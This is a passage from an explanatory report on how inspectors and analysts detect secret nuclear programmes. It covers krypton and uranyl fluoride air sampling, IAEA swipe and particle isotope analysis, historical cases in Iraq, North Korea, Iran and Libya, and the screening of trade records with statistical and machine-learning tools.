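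These figures assume that all the krypton escapes and that the laboratory measures each sample to within 3 percent. They also treat a reading as a detection if it is two standard deviations above normal. That threshold is low enough that, if the variations follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of clean samples will exceed it by chance. Fifty samples a day would then produce about 34 false alarms a month, while a search with a 90 percent chance of success would yield only two or three genuine detections on average.

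Inspectors could return to each suspicious spot the next day, as Schoeppner suggests, but by then the plume may have moved. They could also adopt Kemp and Schlosser's stricter threshold, which would cut the false alarms to about one a month but would also shrink the footprint and require more samples.

Random sampling has an advantage over fixed stations in that the plant's operators cannot know in advance where the next sample will come from. Its cost is mostly in flying. For the Middle East, Schoeppner imagined aircraft based at three airports, each responsible for about 17 samples a day. They would have to fly low, since krypton is usually too dilute to detect above the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere.

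After a confirmed reading, analysts would run a weather model backwards to work out where the air had come from, then compare the result with readings elsewhere, including negative ones. This would narrow the source to a region, and finding the building would still require satellite images, overflights or inspections.

It may be more efficient to start with a suspected region and send aircraft to where a plume should be. Roß simulated this and found that a release of 3.2 TBq usually remained detectable for 24 hours after it ended. The plant in the worked example emits slightly more than that every day. But the method depends on having a good idea of where the plant is.

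### Faster krypton analysis

German monitoring stations traditionally collected about 10 cubic metres of air over a week for each krypton-85 measurement. In 2023, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China published a system that needs 3 litres of air and takes an hour and a half. According to Chromatography Online, the system purifies the krypton and then holds its atoms in a trap so that an instrument can measure how many are krypton-85. Older detectors register krypton-85 atoms only when they decay.

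Smaller samples would make random sampling far more practical. Fifty traditional samples would contain 500 cubic metres of air, while fifty of the new ones would contain 150 litres. If each analysis takes an hour and a half, four instruments could process the fifty smaller samples in a day.

Faster analysis can also reveal a signal that a weekly average would hide. If a plume adds 0.5 becquerels per cubic metre for twelve hours, hourly measurements would show it clearly, but it would raise the weekly average by less than 0.04. Faster analysis cannot remove the plumes from declared plants, which would also appear in sharper detail.

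### Looking for uranium that has met moist air

Centrifuge plants emit nothing comparable to krypton, because most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leak very little. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the exhaust from the large commercial plant at Gronau in Germany carries radioactivity equivalent to 2 grams of natural uranium a year. Most of that was already in the local air before the plant's ventilation drew it in. At the site fence, the uranium concentration is no higher than the regional background.

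Kemp proposed looking instead for uranium hexafluoride leaking from conversion plants. The gas reacts with water vapour to form uranyl fluoride, a solid that drifts as very fine particles. Naturally occurring uranium in dust is usually an oxide, so a molecule containing both uranium and fluorine would stand out. Kemp expected the finest particles to stay in the air for between 4 and 40 days, long enough to travel but not long enough to build up a global background as krypton does.

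Kemp modelled a plant that converts 12.5 tonnes of uranium a year, enough for a low-capacity centrifuge plant to make material for one bomb. In the model, the conversion plant leaked about 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride a day, and uranyl fluoride concentrations 200 to 300 km away reached up to about one ten-millionth of a microgram per cubic metre.

Whether anyone could detect the uranyl fluoride depends on how much other dust the sampler collects. City air typically contains 100 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, so uranyl fluoride would make up one part per billion of the sample. In clean countryside, with 4 micrograms, it would make up 25 parts per billion. Desert air can contain 1,000 micrograms, which would reduce the proportion to 0.1 parts per billion.

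The leak estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Kemp took it from a single American plant of the 1960s, which lost about 0.24 grams of uranium for every kilogram it converted. He argued that a secret programme might build something similar to an old plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials put the loss from a modern plant at about 20 grams for 6 tonnes of uranium, some 70 times less per kilogram. With a leak that small, the sample from city air 200 to 300 km away would contain only about 0.015 parts per billion of uranyl fluoride, below the level Kemp thought many existing methods could detect.

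Kemp made two other assumptions that need testing: that no other conversion plant in the region was emitting the same particles, and that someone could develop a test sensitive enough to detect uranyl fluoride in mixed dust. Several techniques looked promising in 2008, but he could not identify one that was certain to work.

An accident would be much easier to detect than routine leaks. Kemp modelled a spill of 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride and found concentrations at 400 to 800 km about 10,000 times higher than those from routine leaks at half the distance. Most American plants have had an accident with a cylinder of the gas, and inexperienced operators might well have one early on. But an accident may never happen, so a verification system cannot depend on one.

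The evidence for krypton-85 detection is much stronger than the evidence for uranyl fluoride detection. Krypton-85 detection has worked near real plants, and its main problems are background levels and cost. The 200 to 300 km range for uranyl fluoride comes from a model whose most important input could be wrong by a factor of 70.

### What inspectors may do with these methods

The Additional Protocol allows sampling at particular places, and the IAEA routinely uses this to collect dust inside and beside buildings. The protocol also provides for wide-area sampling, but the agency's Board of Governors must first approve the technique, and the agency would have to work out procedures for using it. The agency cannot use this provision in a state without an Additional Protocol.

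The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in 2007 that the IAEA had never used wide-area sampling. Schoeppner wrote in 2018 that its use still required approval from the agency's board, and there is no public sign that the board has granted it since. Roß recounts that an IAEA technical meeting in 2005 recommended against pursuing long-range detection of noble gases because it would be expensive and unlikely to produce a definitive detection.

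In the 2016 review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp attributed the lack of a robust detection system to cost, limited detectors, countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the signals would be. Kemp thought research could improve the prospects but countermeasures would still limit the method.

As far as is publicly known, this judgement still holds in late 2026. Krypton analysis has become much faster, which weakens the objection about detectors, but no inspectorate has announced a system for finding unknown plants by sampling the air. Governments may have their own systems. Schoeppner assumes that the United States and other countries monitor krypton-85 as part of their national technical means, although they publish nothing about it.

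Roß suggests a more modest use of air sampling, which would avoid many of these difficulties. IAEA inspectors already visit nuclear sites in many countries and could collect an air sample each time. The visits are too infrequent and too tied to known sites to amount to a search, but a high reading could reveal undeclared reprocessing at the site or somewhere upwind. Collecting the sample would add little to the cost of the trip.

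## Reading isotopes in dust samples

IAEA inspectors already collect dust when they visit nuclear sites, and it usually reveals far more than an air sample would. Even the best filters let some particles escape, and those that settle on walls and equipment keep the isotopic make-up of the material they came from. A laboratory can measure that make-up in a single particle a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. The result is often strong evidence of what material has been in a building, but much weaker evidence of how it got there.

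### From the wall to the laboratory

The cotton cloth used for a swipe sample is 10 cm square and picks up millions of dust particles. Inspectors do not have to take the sample near the process equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that people and air currents carry particles into corridors and adjoining rooms, and that even thorough washing is unlikely to remove them all.

Because particles travel easily, inspectors can also contaminate their own samples. Wagman's 2022 IAEA article, *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, describes the precautions. Inspectors first swipe their own clothing so that analysts can recognise any particles they brought with them. They then work in pairs, with one handling the used cloths and the other the clean equipment. In Iraq in the early 1990s, a scientist from an American national laboratory apparently left particles from his own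 workplace at several sites, and inspectors unknowingly collected them.

Staff at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, relabel each cloth to conceal its origin and screen it for radioactive material. The agency then assigns it to at least two laboratories for detailed analysis. It also includes blind test samples among the real ones to check the laboratories' accuracy.

In bulk analysis, a laboratory dissolves the whole cloth and measures the amount and average isotopic composition of the uranium and plutonium in it. In particle analysis, technicians vacuum the dust onto a small disc and measure particles individually, usually with a mass spectrometer. One widely used type fires oxygen ions at a particle to knock charged atoms off it. A magnet then bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately.

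### Why a single particle matters

A particle of uranium oxide one micron across weighs about 5 trillionths of a gram. It still contains about 11 billion uranium atoms, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, 5 billion were enough for a full isotopic analysis in 1995.

Averaging can hide such a particle. Suppose a cloth holds 10,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90 percent. The average share of uranium-235 is:

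(10,000 × 0.711 + 1 × 90) / 10,001 ≈ 0.720 percent

This average is only 1.3 percent above the natural value. One instrument commonly used for bulk analysis in 1995 measured the isotope ratio to within about 2 percent, so it could have missed the difference. A more accurate instrument might detect the excess, but about 300 particles enriched to 1 percent would produce the same average.

Dust from an enrichment plant can have nearly the same average enrichment as natural uranium. A plant making 3.5 percent product and 0.3 percent tails produces about seven times as much tails as product. If both leak in that proportion, the average is (3.5 + 7 × 0.3) / 8, or 0.70 percent. Particle analysis would show the enriched and depleted uranium separately.

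Even particle analysis can average isotope ratios when two particles lie close together, because the ion beam can hit both. A particle enriched to 90 percent beside a natural uranium particle of equal size would appear to be about 45 percent enriched. Tomita, Tomita and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles*, found that this effect spoiled 22.5 percent of results from the conventional manual method and 57.5 percent from the conventional automatic one. When they used a micromanipulator to handle the particles individually before the automatic analysis, all the results matched the known values, and the instrument could measure 40 particles overnight.

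### What each isotope indicates

The share of uranium-235 in a particle shows whether the uranium is natural, enriched or depleted, and by how much. A centrifuge plant can leave particles at every level from its tails to its most enriched product, so the highest value in a large set of particles suggests how far the plant has enriched uranium. Uranium with the natural 0.7 percent can also be suspicious if its chemical form or structure shows signs of processing. The IAEA calls such particles "anthropogenic", meaning man-made.

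Uranium-234 makes up about 54 parts per million of natural uranium, and the amount varies slightly between ores, so it can help trace where the uranium was mined. It can also indicate the enrichment method. Centrifuges and diffusion plants concentrate uranium-234 along with uranium-235, because both are lighter than uranium-238. Calutrons and lasers can separate the two lighter isotopes from each other.

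Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so finding it in a particle normally means some of the uranium has been in a reactor. At an enrichment plant, it points to reprocessed uranium, though the reprocessing may have happened in another country.

The most useful ratio in plutonium is plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Weapons-grade plutonium usually contains less than 7 percent plutonium-240, while plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel often contains more than 20 percent. Fallout from old weapons tests is still detectable, so a trace of plutonium is not suspicious in itself.

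Decay products show how long ago someone last purified the material. Purification removes them, and they then build up again at a known rate. Analysts use americium-241 to date plutonium and thorium-230 to date uranium.

### Working from particles to a conclusion

Suppose a country's only declared enrichment plant enriches natural uranium to at most 5 percent. Inspectors swipe a warehouse that, according to its owner, has held nothing but used parts from that plant. The swipes of the inspectors' own clothing are clean, and the laboratory measures 60 particles from the warehouse:

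| Particles | Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.7% | Not detected |
| 12 | 0.3–0.5% | Not detected |
| 7 | 2–5% | Not detected |
| 3 | 45–55% | Present |

Of the 60 particles, 57 match the declared plant's feed, tails and product, so they fit the owner's account. The other three don't, so either the country has secretly made highly enriched uranium or those particles arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad.

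The uranium-236 is evidence that the particles came from imported equipment, because enriching natural uranium could not have produced it. The absence of particles between 5 and 45 percent enrichment points the same way, since a plant enriching uranium to 55 percent would probably leave particles at the levels in between. If local production had spread particles evenly between 5 and 55 percent, the chance of all three falling above 45 percent would be 1 in 125.

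This still doesn't rule out secret production, because the country might have a hidden supply of reprocessed uranium and might have started with material that was already highly enriched. Inspectors would need to swipe the parts separately from the walls and, if possible, sample similar equipment from the foreign supplier. If the supplier's equipment carried the same combination of isotopes, importation would be much more likely than secret production. Until then, the inspectors could conclude that highly enriched uranium had reached the warehouse, but not that the country had made it.

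### Iraq's missing calutrons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They typically had no access to buildings not on their list, even those next door, and they missed the electromagnetic enrichment work at the same site. After the war, Iraq had to open declared and suspected nuclear facilities to inspection. With the calutrons already gone, it invented explanations for the equipment that remained.

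According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the first eight inspections in Iraq produced 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, water and building materials, as well as 389 samples of nuclear material. The early results helped inspectors decide where to sample next. Laboratories found uranium whose isotopic composition did not match anything Iraq had declared, which was surprising because Iraq was not known to have any enrichment capability.

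Some of the uranium was also far more depleted than the tails from commercial plants, which contain 0.3 percent uranium-235. Only electromagnetic or laser enrichment could have produced it, and nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of Western laser developers. Experts still took some time to accept that any country would choose a method as old and inefficient as electromagnetic separation. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence forced Iraqi officials to admit the programme. Inspectors later recovered calutron parts, including a collector that held uranium with only 0.06 percent uranium-235.

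Some odd readings had innocent explanations. One building's concrete contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the level of minable ore, and some samples contained caesium from the Chernobyl accident. Analysis also cleared steel pieces that inspectors had taken for centrifuge parts, because they were not maraging steel.

The IAEA later concluded that routine environmental sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's work, and it has since made swipes part of its inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere if it had expected sampling. Swipes at Tuwaitha might then have revealed nothing, though the move would have made the programme costlier and perhaps easier to detect by other means.

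### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it recovered about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took swipe samples at the Radiochemical Laboratory, and analysts used americium to date the plutonium in them.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. There are about 5 americium-241 atoms for every 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms after one year, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single separation in 1990 should have given them all the same age. The isotopes in the reprocessing waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented.

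The Office of Technology Assessment reports that these results, together with other information, led the IAEA to conclude that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the reprocessing that had taken place. The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, because a small batch and a large one can leave similar dust. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites that might have helped determine the amount, but North Korea refused.

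### Iran's imported centrifuges

In 2003, IAEA swipe samples from Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Iran had told the agency that its centrifuge programme was developed domestically and that it had not enriched any uranium. It then said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts.

The IAEA tested this explanation by sampling centrifuge components that Pakistan, where the parts had originated, supplied in 2005. The results supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium, though they did not account for every particle. Analysts who had treated the first particles as proof that Iran was making weapon-grade uranium would probably have been wrong. But Iran's explanation meant admitting that it had secretly bought centrifuge equipment abroad.

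### Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad

The IAEA later found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. It sampled Turquzabad, a storage site in Tehran, in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) sets out what the agency believes happened at each.

The IAEA assesses that Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore and converted it to oxide between 1999 and 2003, and also made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride. Iran demolished most of its buildings in 2004. Sixteen years later, inspectors still found particles consistent with conversion. Particles also persisted in Syria. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples taken in 2024 at a site linked to the Al-Kibar reactor, which was bombed in 2007, contained particles of processed natural uranium.

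The IAEA found depleted uranium particles at Marivan, where it believes Iran carried out explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles, and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding. It did not change its assessment of the experiments. Depleted uranium has ordinary industrial uses, so the particles are weak evidence of weapons work.

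The particles found at Turquzabad are harder to explain. Satellite images showed workers scraping the ground from November 2018, three months before the inspectors took samples, but the laboratories still found natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236. The agency concluded that shipping containers stored at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It believes some of the containers came from Varamin, but the work at Varamin cannot account for the enriched or depleted particles.

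In its reply, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated, Iran blames sabotage and maintains that Varamin extracted sodium sulphate and that Turquzabad held ordinary goods and scrap. It also says that neither Iran nor the agency can explain the origin of uranium enriched to as much as 18 percent.

The particles alone cannot disprove sabotage, because a planted particle can be identical to one that fell from a container. The case against Iran's sabotage explanation therefore depends on how well the particles fit other evidence. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that satellite images showed containers moving in and out of Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018. The IAEA also had details of how Iran had sorted Varamin's equipment into 13 containers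 by level of contamination. Iran dismisses much of this information as Israeli fabrication. But for sabotage to explain all the evidence, saboteurs would have had to plant suitable particles at more than one site, and someone would have had to forge a matching paper record.

The IAEA's broader conclusions also rely on this other evidence. In June 2025, Grossi told the agency's board that the three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The published particle results do not establish those dates, who ran the sites, or where the enriched uranium was made. They also do not indicate where the material is now. Grossi said the agency could not determine whether it was still outside safeguards, and Iran has made that harder to resolve by refusing access to its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

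Inspectors had nothing useful left to sample at a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled the site and removed the rubble before they arrived in 2004. Clean swipes from such a site would be almost no evidence that it had never held uranium.

### Dating individual particles

If analysts could date the uranium particles, they could check part of Iran's account. Szakal, Simons and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Age-Dating of Individual Uranium Particles*, described a way to do this by counting atoms of thorium-230, which forms as uranium-234 decays. After correcting for the instrument's different sensitivity to the two elements, analysts calculate the age in years:

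Age = (thorium-230 atoms / uranium-234 atoms) / 0.000002822

Ten years after purification, there are about 28 thorium-230 atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms.

Particles are hard to date mainly because so few thorium atoms form. Figures in *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators* (Groopman, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) imply that a particle of 90 percent enriched uranium purified in 1958 and weighing 5 trillionths of a gram now contains about 13,000 thorium-230 atoms, or roughly 200 for each year of its age. A natural uranium particle of the same size would gain fewer than two a year, because it contains so little uranium-234. Twenty years after purification it would have about 30, and the instrument would detect only some of them. Particles like those from Varamin are therefore among the hardest to date. Analysts can combine the counts from many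 particles, but the combined age is misleading if the particles come from different batches.

Groopman and colleagues tested the method on 63 percent enriched uranium that a laboratory had purified on 1 September 2021. They measured particles in nine sessions over about three and a half years. The calculated ages increased in step with the real ones but were consistently about two and a half months too high, because purification had left behind 0.7 percent of the thorium that had built up since 1989. If it had left 10 percent, the particles would have appeared more than three years too old.

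Even an accurate date shows only when the material was last purified. A particle purified in 2001 could have reached a building in 2018, in a container or with a saboteur. The technique is also not yet a routine part of safeguards. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) still listed dating uranium and plutonium in environmental samples among the capabilities for which the agency most needed outside support.

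### How long results take

According to Wagman, laboratories usually take a few days for particle analysis and three to four weeks for bulk analysis. The whole process takes longer because samples must also be shipped, screened, assigned to a laboratory and held until an instrument is free. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, report that the number of environmental samples doubled over a decade to about 600 a year, while the number of laboratories barely grew. An average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. The IAEA's own laboratory can handle no more than a fifth of the samples, and a new outside laboratory needs two to five years to qualify.

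These delays matter little when inspectors are reconstructing a programme that ended twenty years ago. They matter much more if a state with its workshops ready has just diverted highly enriched uranium metal, because it could finish the bomb components before a laboratory completes a bulk analysis.

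## Tracing purchases, people and documents

Swipe sampling works only after someone has handled nuclear material and inspectors know which building to visit. A state usually starts buying equipment and recruiting staff years earlier. Shipping records, rejected orders and former employees can therefore reveal a programme before its plant exists, though this evidence is easier to misread or fake than an isotope ratio.

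### Turning purchases into evidence

Analysts start with a list of what a process needs, such as the equipment in the IAEA's Physical Model, and compare it with what a country's firms are buying. Universities, hospitals and factories buy most of the same things, so a single purchase is rarely strong evidence of weapons production. Analysts look for unusual combinations, quantities and specifications, and for end users (the organisations that will use the goods) with no obvious need for them.

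Suppose a country has 10,000 importing firms, of which 5 percent buy vacuum pumps, 2 percent buy carbon fibre and 1 percent buy mass spectrometers. If these purchases were unrelated, the expected number of firms buying all three would be:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1

The three are often related in practice, because an aerospace laboratory might need all of them. Analysts can use the combination to identify which firm to look at, but they still have to find out what the firm does.

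The specification of the goods is often the best clue, and the manufacturer that receives the order knows much more about it than customs records show. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, explains that one customs code can cover several kinds of controlled goods, and that the descriptions hardly ever give the technical details that define them.

Once analysts know one illicit buyer, they can look for others among its suppliers' customers. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes how the research group C4ADS did this for Pakistan. C4ADS started with 55 companies that the American or Japanese government had linked to the country's nuclear programme, identified their foreign suppliers, and found 3,080 new companies of concern among those suppliers' other Pakistani customers. Analysts can then use company registries, property records and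 shipping data to find out who owns a firm and where its goods go. Governments may also be able to follow the payments.

The United States later added to its export-control list at least six of the companies that C4ADS had rated as particularly high risk, or about 0.2 percent of the 3,080. This suggests that sharing a supplier with a weapons programme is weak evidence, because a company that sells machine tools to such a programme also has many legitimate customers. The percentage isn't a proper measure of accuracy, though, because the American list is incomplete.

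### The IAEA's trade analysts

The IAEA set up a trade analysis unit in November 2004, after Libya's secret programme revealed an international network of suppliers. Tarvainen, the unit's head, wrote in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the agency had no specific tools for investigating such networks. In 2006 the agency began asking governments for details of exports they had blocked and orders their companies had turned down. Refused orders do not appear in customs statistics, but they may contain the exact specifications the buyer wanted.

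States provide this information voluntarily. By the end of 2007 the agency had approached about 20 states, and several were providing it. In 2009 the agency still did not regularly receive the export denials that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, share with one another.

Much of the unit's routine work is comparing records. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows an analyst who checks a state's declarations against public trade databases, looking for differences in quantities, dates, names and addresses. The agency regularly monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts, and looks at goods such as lasers, pressure sensors and carbon fibre case by case. If records don't match, the agency can question the state or send inspectors. But states do not have to declare most industrial imports, so there is often no declaration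 to compare with the trade record.

### Searching trade records by machine

Arterburn and colleagues also tested two kinds of software, one of which recognised known buyers even when shipping records spelled their names differently. It flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments, and analysts checked these in about an hour and found two false alarms. However, the program was poor at finding companies that were not already on a list.

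The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary records and reconstruct them. The researchers trained it without any shipments by companies linked to a weapons programme, so it reconstructed that kind of shipment badly. Analysts then investigated unknown companies whose shipments produced similarly large errors. They got 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the United States later listed at least four of the companies.

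One lead was a company about 30 minutes from an enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers, valves and measuring instruments, but the researchers found no evidence of its business online or in company registries. Analysts tracing the suppliers of known buyers had missed it because it had no recorded trade with any of those buyers. The United States later acted against two of the company's suppliers.

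Finding four companies among 50 leads is a far better yield than finding six among 3,080, but nobody knows how many illicit buyers the autoencoder missed. In Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the study had found "certain limited cases" where machine learning was useful.

More recent work has made parts of this search easier. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026) used language models to map the suppliers and customers of 130,685 firms from short search-engine extracts, with Chinese supply chains as its test case. Full pages yielded about 20 times as many relationships but required about 250 times as much text, so the extracts give a first map with many links missing. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising but preliminary results from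 using language models to sort goods into export-control categories.

False leads remain the main difficulty. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) tested a similar approach for a different treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The software flagged 1,288 of 100,000 trade records for priority review by customs officers. At the same rate, the 800 million records that C4ADS held in 2021 would produce about 10 million to review. Forgery could add to the burden, and RUSI's *Algorithms of Evasion* warns that AI-generated documents could overwhelm existing checks.

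Trade data may be more useful for deciding which countries deserve attention. In *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, Lee, Lim and Yim (2026) found that such data helped predict a country's proliferation risk. The most informative customs code covered signalling explosives, ahead of the code for nuclear reactors and their parts. Such a correlation can't identify a company or a plant. No public evidence yet shows that the newer tools find illicit nuclear buyers more reliably than the 2021 pilot did.

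### The Khan network and Libya's order

A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs and supplier lists while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's programme, then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya placed the most ambitious order, for 10,000 centrifuges, enough for about ten significant quantities a year. Khan's associates had parts made in several countries, including at a factory in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai.

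American and British intelligence services eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to divert to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already negotiating secretly with both governments, and in December it announced it would give up its weapons programmes. It handed over its equipment and documents, including a bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

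The operation stopped Libya well before it could make a bomb, and Libya had never received the rotors for its main order. But the operation came late. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) cites an American commission's finding that Libya's programme had gone undetected for about 16 years. According to Tarvainen, the IAEA had noticed weak signs but could not tell whether they mattered. Even the Americans knew far more about what Libya was buying than about how it was using the purchases.

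Part of the delay was deliberate. Sokolski writes that the United States already had intelligence about Khan but acted on it late. Waiting can help investigators identify the rest of a network, but it also lets suppliers keep delivering, and by 2003 Iran had already received Khan's designs and parts.

The scandal did improve the search for later networks. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit it with prompting analysts to combine trade, shipping and network data. They argue that detection tends to improve in bursts after crises.

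### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and Jordanian authorities seized a shipment. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for the bodies of small artillery rockets, which Iraq had been making from similar tubes since the 1980s. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists.

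The two sides were looking at the same tubes:

| Feature | As centrifuge rotors | As rocket bodies |
|---|---|---|
| High-strength aluminium | Suitable | Suitable, and Iraq already used it |
| 81 mm wide and 900 mm long | Poor fit | Match |
| Walls 3.3 mm thick | Much too thick | Match |
| Very precise manufacture | Expected | Surprising at the time |
| Secret purchase | Expected | Expected, because UN sanctions barred the import |

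The alloy and the secrecy did little to show whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, because they fitted both. The dimensions strongly favoured rockets. Only the precision favoured centrifuges, but investigators later learned that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specification to make their rockets more accurate.

The CIA's view nevertheless prevailed in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which recorded the dissents. One reason was that the US Army's conventional weapons experts wrongly advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets, which seemed to rule out the alternative. Another was that the intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. The Department of Energy also weakened its own dissent by accepting, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting the programme. Senior officials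 then described the tubes to the public with more certainty than the experts' disagreement justified.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and investigated the rocket programme. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything other than rockets. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. After the war, the American-led Iraq Survey Group also concluded that the tubes were for rockets and found that Iraq had not restarted its centrifuge programme.

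### Could a state do without imports?

A search for suspicious purchases fails if a state doesn't need to make any. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, and his team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

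By Kemp's count, 17 of the 20 countries began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict, and 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic account by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives the second figure as 13. Where the dates are known, countries took about two years on average to get a basic design ready for mass production. Newer tools such as 3D printing may further reduce the need for imports.

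Programmes that did not depend on foreign suppliers were also hard to detect. The United States learned about the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants only after the country collapsed, 34 years after the first large one opened. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American analysts stated confidently that China had no centrifuge technology, but Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of centrifuges. Kemp therefore worries that shutting down the black market could encourage states to work without foreign suppliers, leaving less for outsiders to detect.

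The main reply is that states seeking weapons have often bought abroad even when they might not have needed to. Kemp himself notes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all began their own centrifuge work and then turned to foreign suppliers, which created opportunities for detection. exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* says that Iraq's centrifuge managers realised in the 1980s that they could not make parts for a modern Western machine accurately enough, and planned their programme around foreign help. They might not have needed that help for a simpler machine, but they didn't choose one.

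This reply has a weakness, because outsiders know most about the programmes they noticed. Buying abroad doesn't guarantee discovery either. Iraq bought abroad for its centrifuge programme, which remained secret until after the 1991 war.

Kemp's evidence also has limits. Several of the countries that succeeded alone, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and faced no sanctions. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled because their institutions could not run a research programme well. A working centrifuge is also only part of a plant. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that an American study in 1960 attributed an important part of the development time to connecting large numbers of machines, whereas Kemp considers building the plant technically easier than designing the centrifuge.

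According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp thinks export controls help to limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and he does not want to abolish them. For someone searching for a hidden plant, his argument matters most when trade records show no suspicious purchases. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret centrifuge programme, and that half of such programmes would make detectable purchases. If the analysts find none, the probability falls only to about 5 percent.

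### Exiles and the exposure of Natanz

People inside a programme can explain what a building is for, which is often unclear from trade records and satellite images. Their information may reach the public through groups with strong political motives.

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, held a press conference in Washington and named Natanz as a secret nuclear site. It had the location right but mistakenly described the site as a fuel production plant. In December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and identified the site as a probable centrifuge plant. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* notes that the programme had by then been secret for more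 than 15 years.

It is still unclear where the group got its information. Some journalists have reported that it came from Israeli intelligence, and American agencies reportedly knew about the site already. The group's motive was obvious, but anyone with access to satellite images could check the location.

The group's later claims have been less reliable. In 2015 it announced that Iran had a secret underground enrichment site in Tehran called Lavizan-3. Outside analysts traced the group's photograph of a heavy steel door to the website of an Iranian company that made safes. The group had been right about Natanz, but the accuracy of one claim does not establish whether another is true.

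### How governments exposed Fordow

Governments themselves made the Fordow plant public. On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, without saying where. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years and had waited to disclose it until they were confident of its purpose. They believed Iran had declared the plant only because it had discovered that they knew about it.

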